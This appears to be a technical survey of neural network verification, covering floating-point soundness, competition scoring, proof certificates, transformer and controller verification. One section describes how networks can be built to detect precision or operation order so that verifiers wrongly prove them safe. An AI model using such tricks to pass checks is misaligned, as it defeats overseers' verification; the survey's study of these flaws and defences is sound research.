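The proofs described so far concern a network that computes with real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. A verifier that uses floating-point arithmetic can therefore make mistakes. Even a correct proof about the real-number network may not hold for the program that implements it.

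### Where rounding comes in

Networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven decimal digits, while double precision keeps about sixteen. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives simple examples of rounding errors. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 has one binary digit too many and rounds to 2²⁴. Double precision gives the right answer, 1, but has the same problem with larger numbers. For example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, though reordering it as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

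The order of additions therefore matters, and the user doesn't always control it. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small processors and may combine their results in a different order each time, so the same input can produce slightly different outputs.

LP and MILP solvers also have tolerances. By default, a solver might accept a binary variable that is within 0.00001 of a whole number. If the big-M encoding uses a loose bound of u = 100,000, then d = 0.00001 lets an "inactive" neuron output 1. This kind of error enlarges the feasible set, so it tends to produce false counterexamples, which are easy to detect by running the network. Rounding errors inside the solver are more dangerous because they can make it discard a case that contains a real counterexample.

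### Verified networks that misbehave

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that MIPVerify reports as robust even though the running network misclassifies a nearby image. They used digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on adversarial examples, and ran them with five convolution routines, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. Their search had three steps:

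1. Darken a test image until it is only just robust, so that MIPVerify proves robustness for this brightness but not for one lower by 10⁻⁷.
2. Use the verifier to find the image in the surrounding box with the smallest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Change that image's pixels at random by up to 0.0000002, staying inside the box, until the network misclassifies it.

The last step works because a tiny change to the input also changes the rounding errors, which can move the scores by much more than the change itself. In one test, Jia and Rinard confirmed that every ReLU kept its state, so rounding alone caused the jumps in the scores. They found misclassified images for all five routines but had to search separately for each.

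Borderline images like these exist for almost any classifier. If an image that is robustly classified as a 7 changes gradually into one that isn't a 7, the worst-case margin passes through every small positive value. But the attack only works on borderline images, so a property that holds by a comfortable margin is safe from it.

An attacker who also supplies the network has more ways to fool a verifier. Jia and Rinard fooled CROWN by choosing the network's architecture and weights. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Dániel Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the MILP solver that a complete verifier relied on. According to Szász and colleagues, bound-propagation verifiers that handle rounding soundly don't have this weakness.

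Szász and colleagues found a way to mislead those verifiers too, using networks that behave differently depending on how they are run. The small network can illustrate the idea. Suppose someone adds three neurons that ignore the input and always output 2²⁴, 1 and 2²⁴, and later neurons that compute

s = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and t = ReLU(1 − s).

The new output is y + 10t. In exact arithmetic, s = 1 and t = 0, so the output never exceeds 2. In single precision, adding from left to right gives s = 0 and t = 1, so the output is at least 10 for every input. A verifier's proof that y + 10t ≤ 2.5 is therefore correct for exact arithmetic, but the network violates this bound on every input when it runs in single precision with that order of addition.

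Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations and change their outputs accordingly. Every verifier tested gave wrong results for these networks. The attacker has to know how the network will be run, so this mainly concerns people who verify networks from untrusted sources.

### Guarding against rounding errors

One defence is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the resulting interval always contains the exact result. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but their description in Ladner and colleagues limits the claim to CPUs, not GPUs.

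With outward rounding in single precision, the verifier encloses 2²⁴ + 1 between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, so s lies in [0, 2] and t in [0, 1], and the proof correctly fails for the altered network. But double precision represents these values exactly, so a verifier that uses it finds s = 1 and wrongly proves the property. A single-precision verifier makes the same error if it subtracts before adding the 1. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic bounds the floating-point result if it follows an order of operations that makes the result as small or as large as possible. Finding such an order for a whole network is much harder than ordinary bound propagation.

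Another defence is to prove a slightly stronger property and leave the difference as a safety margin. In the original small network, single-precision rounding changes y by less than a millionth, so proving y ≤ 2.499999 guarantees that the computed output stays below 2.5. The margin has to come from a proven limit on the rounding error, and Jia and Rinard warn that ad hoc adjustments don't give a guarantee. For the altered network, the proven limit would be about 10, which would expose the problem.

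A verifier can also directly model the arithmetic that the deployed network uses. SMT solvers can represent floating-point operations exactly, but Jia and Rinard note that SMT tools for neural networks use inexact arithmetic for speed. Manino and colleagues study verification of the network's software, including its floating-point operations.

Switching the network to fixed-point arithmetic may be easier. Fixed-point numbers are whole numbers with an implied scale, so adding them in any order gives the same sum unless it overflows. Szász and colleagues point out that the rounding error in fixed-point arithmetic is bounded, which makes it possible to verify the network as it actually runs. This seems to suit small controllers, where the engineers choose both the network and the hardware.

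### What counts as a counterexample?

The annual competition had the same problem in 2025. Wu explained in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (2025) that some inputs violated a property on one computer but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, checking counterexamples once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Adding the tolerance moved nnenum from sixth place to fifth and NNV from fifth to sixth.

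The swap came mostly from 200 robustness properties of CIFAR-100 classifiers. Kaulen and colleagues credit NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 properties must have counted as both proved and refuted. NNV had no penalties and the best score on this benchmark without the tolerance, but received 19 penalties with it.

A tolerance can also make a true property look false. For example, the small network's maximum is 2, so y ≤ 2.00005 is true. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would count as a counterexample. With the same tolerance on the inputs, x₁ could be 1.0001, which gives y = 2.0002. One tool could then prove the property while another reported a counterexample, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

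In 2026, Ladner and colleagues removed the tolerance on inputs and treated outputs as follows:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns 10 points and refutes any other tool's claim to have proved the property.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns 10 points, but the counterexample can't be used against other tools.
- If the output misses by more, the tool loses 150 points.

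The organisers compute the output themselves with fixed versions of the software on an ordinary processor. This makes the decision reproducible, but their computation also rounds its results, so another computer could still give a different answer for an input very close to the threshold.

### Counting wrong answers

Programming mistakes can also lead to false proofs, which are hard to notice unless someone finds a counterexample. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proving all 200 properties of two small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the properties for which they could find counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose any false proofs among the other 77.

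SoundnessBench, proposed by the team behind α,β-CROWN, addresses this by including false properties whose counterexamples its designers know. In 2025, all 50 of its properties were false, yet NeuralSAT reported 12 as proved and CORA reported 18. Both tools earned points for these false proofs under the rule without a tolerance, but were penalised for all 30 under the rule with one. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that future competitions should consider using the known answers directly.

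The 2026 version had 60 properties, not all of them false. NeuralSAT received eight penalties, and α,β-CROWN received one on its own team's benchmark. Vibecheck solved 53 properties without a penalty.

The following table gives the number of penalised answers on all benchmarks in the main part of the competition. A dash means that the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
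| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| Vibecheck, Bright, n2v | – | – | 0 |

These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so a high number doesn't necessarily mean that a tool's proofs are unreliable. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Agate received 46 penalties on ACAS Xu, where 47 of the properties are false, so its search may have worked well.

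NeuralSAT's increase may also be due more to the rules than to the tool. Of its 94 penalties in 2026, 86 came from a set of sentence classifiers on which it had none in 2025 under either rule. Both competition reports list the same version of its code, so the stricter check on inputs is a plausible cause.

Developers can catch some bugs by testing. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it has computed. For example, if a bug set u to 0.5 for a neuron in the small network, the sample x₁ = x₂ = 1 would expose it, because the pre-activation there is 2. But passing such tests doesn't prove the bounds are correct.

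### Certificates for proofs

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists needs another kind of evidence, called a proof certificate. Modern verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that proving them correct is usually impractical. With a certificate, only the much simpler program that checks it has to be reliable, so it matters less how the verifier was written. Vibecheck's developers, for instance, wrote their verifier in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

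For a single case in the search tree, the certificate comes from Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when the inequalities can be multiplied by non-negative numbers and added to give a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −0.5. Gokavarapu describes a checker that uses exact fractions to test that no multiplier is negative, that all the variables cancel, and that the number left on the right is negative.

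Proving y ≤ 2.5 for the small network required three cases. A counterexample would need y > 2.5, so it is enough to show that y ≥ 2.5 is impossible in each case.

| Case | Inequalities and multipliers | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 1 inactive | 1 × (h₂ − x₁/2 + x₂/2 ≤ 1), ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1), ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1), 1 × (−h₂ ≤ −2.5) | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| Both active | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1), 1 × (−2x₁ ≤ −2.5) | 0 ≤ −0.5 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1), 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1), 1 × (−x₁ − x₂ ≤ −2.5) | 0 ≤ −0.5 |

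In the first case, y equals h₂, and the first inequality is the top side of neuron 2's triangle. In the other two cases, y is an affine function of the inputs, and the last inequality gives y ≥ 2.5.

The checker also has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, so the certificate includes a proof tree that records the verifier's splits, with a list of multipliers at each leaf. The checker confirms that every split in the tree has both an active and an inactive branch.

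The triangle in the first case is valid only if z₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the certificate must also prove those bounds. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2, which proves the upper bound. No such combination could prove the false bound z₂ ≤ 0.5, so the checker would reject a proof that relies on it.

Some steps need more than linear combinations. For example, if z is at most 1, then h is also at most 1. This follows from the definition of the ReLU, but not from the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z alone. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that a certificate handles such steps with separate proof rules alongside the multipliers.

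### Producing and checking certificates

Omri Isac and colleagues introduced this method for verifiers that combine LP solving with case splitting, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), and implemented it in Marabou. Their multipliers combine the network's equations, and the checker uses the bounds on each variable to show that the result can't be zero. This form tolerates small errors in the multipliers. For example, changing the multiplier of x₁ ≤ 1 from ½ to 0.4999 in the first case above would leave −0.0001x₁ on the left, so the variables would no longer cancel. But the contradiction would remain, because x₁ is at most 1, which makes this term at least −0.0001, while the right side is about −0.5.

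If a numerical error makes Marabou wrongly discard a case, the check fails for that case and the user gets a warning. A slower solver that also produces proofs can then redo the case, and its proof can replace the faulty part of the tree.

Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou, so users still have to trust some of the same code. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describe a separate checker written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The later paper proves the half of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on, which says that if valid multipliers exist, there is no solution. It then links this result to the original question about the network.

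Certificates take extra memory and computing time. Marabou's method keeps two lists of multipliers for each variable, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound, and updates them whenever a bound improves. Each list has one multiplier per equation. An ACAS Xu network has 305 equations and 610 variables (inputs, pre-activations, neuron outputs and final scores), so the method maintains about 370,000 multipliers during the search.

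The finished proof can be much larger because every case needs its own multipliers, and β-CROWN can need hundreds of thousands of cases for one property. Cutting planes reduce the number of cases, but a certificate would also have to justify every cut. Checking one case takes little computation, and Gokavarapu shows that a case never needs more multipliers than the number of variables plus one.

The fastest verifiers already compute much of what a certificate needs. For example, the slopes and multipliers in β-CROWN specify how to combine the constraints into a bound, and a checker could repeat that calculation in exact arithmetic. Hai Duong and colleagues, who develop NeuralSAT, have published a method for generating and checking proofs. The competition doesn't require certificates yet, though Ladner and colleagues list them as a long-term goal.

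### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate that is valid in real-number arithmetic may not hold for the network running in floating point. The altered network with the output y + 10t would have a valid certificate for y + 10t ≤ 2.5, but it would still output at least 10 in single precision. A guarantee for the running network requires a proven limit on its rounding errors or a model of the arithmetic it actually uses.

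Marabou's certificates also apply only to piecewise-linear activations. For a sigmoid or tanh, the checker would need a proof that the verifier's linear bounds enclose the curve.

A certificate shows that a particular list of constraints has no solution. If the verifier has misread the network or the property, a valid certificate can prove the wrong claim. This was a real risk in the competition until recently, because the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, had no precise syntax. Each tool had its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different versions of the language. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsers that can be used from several programming languages.

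## What current verifiers can solve

Much of the evidence about what verifiers can do in practice comes from the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which began in 2020. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The winner settled 94% of the problems in the main track, but that figure depends heavily on the choice of problems.

### How the competition works

A benchmark is a set of related problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks are in the ONNX format and the properties in VNN-LIB. On the VNN-COMP website, the organisers ask people who propose benchmarks to generate the problems from a random seed. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, the teams had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final problems. A team can therefore tune its tool to a type of problem, but not to the exact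 problems in the test.

The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Teams can choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, or one with fewer processors and a GPU. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools used the same type of GPU machine, with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which normally total at most six hours.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Timeouts and "unknown" earn nothing, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. Speed earns no bonus. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up each tool's scores. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

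The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. In 2026 it had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks, so a tool that came first on every benchmark would have scored 2,400. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that came ninth.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems answered |
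| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

### How hard are the problems?

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs a projected gradient descent attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN bounds. If both fail, it returns "unknown". It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran on the machine without a GPU.

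SuperSimple still solved 46% of the problems. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. This suggests that an ordinary attack can disprove most of the false properties in the competition, and that the more elaborate methods matter mainly for proving the true ones.

Verifiers would probably have proved more properties if some benchmark designers hadn't removed easy problems. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, filtered several of them to exclude properties that simple linear bounds could prove. Kaulen's own benchmark of networks trained for robustness deliberately mixes easy and hard problems. For each of the six networks, it contains two properties that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three on which it had timed out.

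Other benchmarks inflate the totals. Nearly a third of all the problems concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The winner could easily have scored 60% or 99% on a different selection, so the competition is better for comparing tools than for predicting whether a verifier will work on a new network. Running something like SuperSimple on the new network is a useful first test that takes little compute.

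### What a property file can express

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. For the property y ≤ 2.5 of the small network, the file would require both inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and the output to be above 2.5. If the verifier shows that no input meets these conditions, the property holds.

VNN-LIB 1.0 assumed a single network with one input array and one output array, so it couldn't express many natural properties directly. One example is the property that raising x₁ in the small network while keeping x₂ fixed never lowers y. A counterexample would be a pair of inputs, so the file has to refer to two runs of the same network. With version 1.0, users had to merge two copies into one larger network before verification. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the verifier then can't share bounds between the copies, and that the merged file isn't the one that runs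 in the finished product.

Version 2.0 lets a file declare several networks and state that two of them are identical. Each network can have several inputs and outputs, and conditions can also refer to values in hidden layers. The file must give the number type of each variable, such as 32-bit floating point, whereas version 1.0 left it up to each verifier whether variables were treated as real numbers.

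The file still depends on ONNX to define the network itself, and ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but had announced no release date by 2026. Roy and colleagues avoid this problem by listing what a network format must supply, including its number types and the function each model computes, and defining VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They used Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, to check the definitions for consistency.

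All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 came in versions 1.0 and 2.0, so tools could use 1.0 if they didn't support something in 2.0. The extended track takes benchmarks with fewer votes, and four of its six came only in version 2.0. One of them covers monotonicity of the ACAS Xu networks. Only six tools scored in that track, and α,β-CROWN came first on every benchmark in it.

### A verifier written with an AI coding agent

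The verifier Vibecheck finished less than 3% behind the winner in its first competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software that a language model writes from a person's instructions, often without the person reviewing the code. O'Reilly's *Vibe Coding, Vibe Checking, and Vibe Blogging* gives the example of a file-conversion script whose user hadn't looked at any of its code and so couldn't be sure it did nothing unexpected.

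The result is strong evidence that a coding agent can turn published verification methods into a fast, competitive tool. Most of Vibecheck's parts, such as zonotopes, MILP solving and optimised ReLU slopes, come from earlier research. Its developers call its GPU-based branch-and-bound solver "maybe new".

Someone without Bak's experience might not have managed the same. He also works on nnenum, helps to organise the competition and proposed or co-proposed three of its regular benchmarks, so he knew which methods were worth combining and how to test them. The thousands of problems from earlier years probably helped too, since a coding agent does better when it can check its work automatically.

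The score also does not prove that Vibecheck's code is correct. Vibecheck received no penalties, which is reassuring, but the competition can miss false proofs, whether a person or an AI wrote the tool.

### Why parameter counts mislead

Networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The table shows some of them. The last column gives the number of input values that can change within a property.

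| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 |
| cGAN, road image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |

VGG16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but in its easiest properties only one input value varies, so the network's output is a function of one number. Apart from the network's size, checking such a property is much simpler than checking a transformer while all 3,072 inputs vary. In other properties in the VGG16 benchmark, all 150,528 input values vary, so "verifying a network with 138 million parameters" could refer to either kind of property.

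Another reason the lattice networks are misleading is that many of their parameters are zero. Their natural form has many separate computation paths, and the benchmark's designer introduced the zeros by stacking these paths into ordinary layers so that more tools could read the networks.

The size of the input set also matters because it determines how many neurons are unstable. In the small network with a box of inputs around (0.5, 0), both neurons are always active up to ε = 0.25, so a single affine function describes the whole box. Above 0.25, both become unstable. Adding a million neurons that are active throughout the box would barely make the property harder to verify, since a verifier could merge them into the other layers.

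MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, shows how small the input sets can be. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and must recognise an object despite camera movements on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. A proof for such small movements is still correct, but a robot's camera will shake far more.

The number of parameters does affect how much memory a verifier needs. Standard implementations of bound propagation have to fit the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one GPU, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* identifies as a practical limit. The coefficients can take more space than the weights. The last convolutional layers of VGG16 have about 100,000 neurons each, so bounding every neuron in one of them by a linear function of all 150,528 inputs requires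 15 billion coefficients. These take up 60 gigabytes in single precision, compared with about half a gigabyte for all the network's weights. A verifier can save memory by bounding the neurons in smaller batches, but this takes longer. The paper instead adapts two methods that developers use to spread the training of large models over several GPUs.

### Transformers and language models

Even small transformers are hard to verify, because verifiers need approximate bounds for softmax and products of variables as well as for the ReLUs. To make verification easier, the models in the vision transformer benchmark have only two or three layers and use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, far below the usual accuracy on that dataset.

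Some work on language verifies a classifier that runs on a transformer's output, but not the transformer itself. The competition's sentence classifiers take their input from Sentence-BERT, a transformer that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. In one of the two datasets, the classifier has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box around all their embeddings. Verification means proving that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

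The proof doesn't cover the language model itself, or any rewording whose embedding falls outside the box. Many points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample isn't necessarily something a user could type.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses all of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether the model's preferred next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same when the input embeddings change by a small amount ε. The method uses the network's derivatives to build a set of possible outputs, but only for a limited number of the 50,257 tokens, because covering all of them would be impractical. With ε = 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

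These certificates can be wrong, so they are not proofs in the sense used for ReLU networks. The method depends on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some of the certificates were wrong. With a multiplier of 2, none were wrong in 150 tests on GPT-2 and 300 on a much smaller model. This is good evidence that errors are rare at that setting, but they are still possible.

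A sound method must prove a bound on every approximation error. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies such a method to language models, using CORA's zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points formed by adding fixed vectors to a centre point, with each vector multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Affine layers map a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. For other layers, the verifier uses a linear approximation and adds a new vector to cover the error.

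In the small network, the approximation for each ReLU is h = z/2 + ½ + e/2, where e can be anything from −1 to 1. Adding the two neurons gives

y = x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2 ≤ 3,

the same bound as the triangle relaxation. In a transformer, these errors accumulate over many layers. Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 project by the NeuralSAT team that works towards a set representation for large GPT models.

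Even a strict proof for GPT-2 would cover only tiny changes to the embeddings, usually much smaller than the change from replacing one word with another. Checking every possible text isn't feasible either, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ inputs of just 20 tokens. For many things people want from a language model, such as not giving dangerous advice, nobody knows how to write the output condition as inequalities on token scores.

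### Is writing the property the hard part?

One criticism of the field is that it has focused on solving verification problems and neglected which problems to solve. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes the specification as coming from outside the network. Developers have to turn it into a training objective and a formal property to verify, and the two may not match. They may also need to convert the network into a form the verifier can read, which could introduce another mismatch.

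Daggitt (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, credits the field with impressive progress on linear properties of small and medium-sized networks, but reports that using the algorithms in practice has been harder than expected. Slides for the same talk, published by the Topos Institute (2025), divide a full safety proof into steps. With ACAS Xu as the example, these would be:

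1. State what the advisories must be like, in terms of real distances, angles and speeds.
2. Prove that advisories of this kind keep the aircraft apart.
3. Translate the statement into a property of the numbers that enter and leave the network.
4. Prove that the translation is correct.
5. Prove the property of the network.

Neural network verifiers handle the last step, and interactive theorem provers, in which a person guides a program through a proof, can handle the second. The slides mark the fourth with question marks. That step involves a seemingly trivial conversion, because the ACAS Xu networks take scaled distances as input rather than feet. In property 3, the range from 1,500 to 1,800 feet becomes roughly −0.3035 to −0.2986. If someone gets this conversion wrong, the verifier can produce a valid proof about the wrong encounters.

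Perception tasks are harder to specify. In the cGAN benchmark, a network generates a picture of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula can measure the distance in a picture, so a second network estimates it, and the property requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but the picture may still not show a vehicle at that distance.

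The limits of the VNN-LIB format can also affect how a property is written. In a benchmark about power grids, the designers had to put the grid's equations inside the network because VNN-LIB had no sine or cosine. Version 2.0 doesn't have them either, as its arithmetic consists of addition, subtraction and multiplication.

The criticism applies less to networks that replace ordinary software. A network that predicts where a record is in a database has an obvious specification, which is a limit on its prediction error. Monotonicity is also easy to state. An imperfect property can still be useful, as when a counterexample to one of the ACAS Xu properties led the developers to retrain a network. Faster verifiers let engineers prove more about these systems. For image classifiers, writing a better property and proving it are both unsolved problems, and for language models there is usually no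 property to prove.

### Could proofs support safety claims about general AI?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes an ambitious answer to the specification problem. The proposal combines a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Such a proof would cover the consequences of the network's output as well as the output itself.

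The case for trying is that testing can't rule out rare failures, which is a serious weakness if one failure could be catastrophic. AI could also do much of the work of building the models and finding the proofs. People wouldn't have to trust the AI that found a proof, because a small, independent checker could confirm the proof. But they would still have to judge whether the world model and the specification were right.

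In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argues that this last requirement is the main obstacle. A proof applies to a mathematical model, and the threats people worry about most involve biology, human behaviour and other things that nobody can model precisely enough. Even a good model would need accurate measurements of its starting conditions, and faster verifiers wouldn't solve either problem.

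Max Tegmark, a co-author of the proposal, suggests a way to avoid verifying large networks. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, he proposes using powerful networks to learn new algorithms and knowledge, extracting what they learn into formally verified software, and deploying that software instead of the networks. He conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to extract a larger share of what they know. If so, unstable neurons and the size of the original network would no longer matter. But some abilities, such as recognising a face, may have no compact program to extract, and the resulting software would still need a specification.

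Current verifiers provide little support for safety claims about general AI systems. Their strict proofs mostly concern small networks or small input sets, and almost none of the competition's properties include a model of the world. The proposal could more realistically start in narrower settings, such as a network that steers a vehicle or balances a pole. There, engineers can write down the equations of the physical system and the states it must avoid, so the proof can include the network's effects on the world.

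## Neural network controllers over a finite time

A proof about a controller has to cover a sequence of decisions, because each output of the network changes its next input. The physical system that the network controls is called the plant, and its state is a list of numbers, such as a pole's angle and how fast it is turning. The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which the controller reads the state and chooses a control input, such as a torque, and the plant moves to a new state. Most controllers are sampled, meaning they read the state at fixed intervals, perhaps every 0.1 seconds, and hold the control input constant in between.

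The reachable set at a given time consists of every state the system can be in at that time, starting from a given set of initial states. The system is safe up to a time limit if none of its reachable sets until then contains an unsafe state. It is certain to reach a goal if one of the sets lies inside the goal region. Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so most tools compute over-approximations. If these contain no unsafe states, the system is safe, but if they contain any, the check is inconclusive.

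### Why a proof about the network is not enough

VerticalCAS, which is related to ACAS Xu, tells a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. It consists of nine small ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) checked these networks together with the motion of the aircraft.

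In one encounter, the aircraft is 129 feet above an intruder and descending at 22.5 feet per second. The system sensibly advises a climb in each of the next three seconds. The pilot may respond with an upward acceleration of 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 feet per second squared. With the weakest response, the vertical gap shrinks to 97.7 feet after three seconds, below the required 100 feet. With the middle response and the same advisories, the gap never falls below 102 feet.

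The property "the network advises a climb" holds in both cases, so it can't show whether the aircraft keeps its distance. That depends on how quickly a climb takes effect, which is a fact about the plant. (The aircraft are still 22 seconds from meeting horizontally, so the first case is a violation but not yet a collision.)

### Keeping the state and the control together

A simple way to include the plant is to bound the network's output with an ordinary verifier and then put that range into the plant's equations. This is sound, but it can be far too pessimistic. Take a plant with a single number x as its state, which changes at each step to x' = x + u, and a controller with two ReLU neurons:

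u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

This gives u = −0.5x whatever the sign of x, so x' = 0.5x and the state halves at every step. If the initial set is [−1, 1], the reachable sets after one and two steps are [−0.5, 0.5] and [−0.25, 0.25].

A verifier that analyses only the network correctly bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding that range to x's range of [−1, 1] gives [−1.5, 1.5]. At the next step, the bounds on u widen to ±0.75 and the computed set grows to [−2.25, 2.25], so a system that converges to zero appears to diverge. The error comes from including impossible pairs such as x = 1 with u = 0.5, when the controller's actual output at x = 1 is −0.5. Interval arithmetic introduces the same kind of error inside a network, but here it recurs at every time step.

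The remedy is to bound x' directly, with the state and the controller in the same problem. A MILP with the constraint x' = x − 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ and the usual inequalities for the two neurons gives the exact range, ±0.5. In this example linear bounds are enough too. With lower slopes of 1, bound propagation shows that

−0.75x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.75x + 0.25.

Adding x to all three parts puts x' between 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25, which is again within ±0.5. The bounds on u are not exact, but they keep its dependence on x.

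### One MILP for several time steps

If the plant is linear or piecewise linear, the verifier can encode a time step as it would a few more network layers. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) builds one MILP with a copy of the controller and the plant for each step. Each copy's output state is the next copy's input. Constraints place the first state in the initial set and the last one in the unsafe set. The paper proves that this program has a solution exactly when the system can reach an unsafe state in that number of steps. A solution also contains the whole trajectory, so an engineer can see how the system became unsafe. To cover every step up to a limit, the verifier solves one program for each number of steps.

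For the halving system, a two-step program has four binary variables and gives the exact range of ±0.25, but each extra step adds another set of binary variables. Akintunde and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a network has to hold upright, with 20 control steps per second. The pendulum started up to 2.8 degrees off vertical, possibly still falling, and they checked whether it could lean by 1.8 degrees or more after a given number of steps.

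| Steps | Binary variables (approximate) | Solving time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 246 | 0.06 seconds |
| 2 | 492 | 0.16 seconds |
| 4 | 984 | 2.17 seconds |
| 6 | 1,476 | 16.91 seconds |
| 8 | 1,968 | 83.29 seconds |

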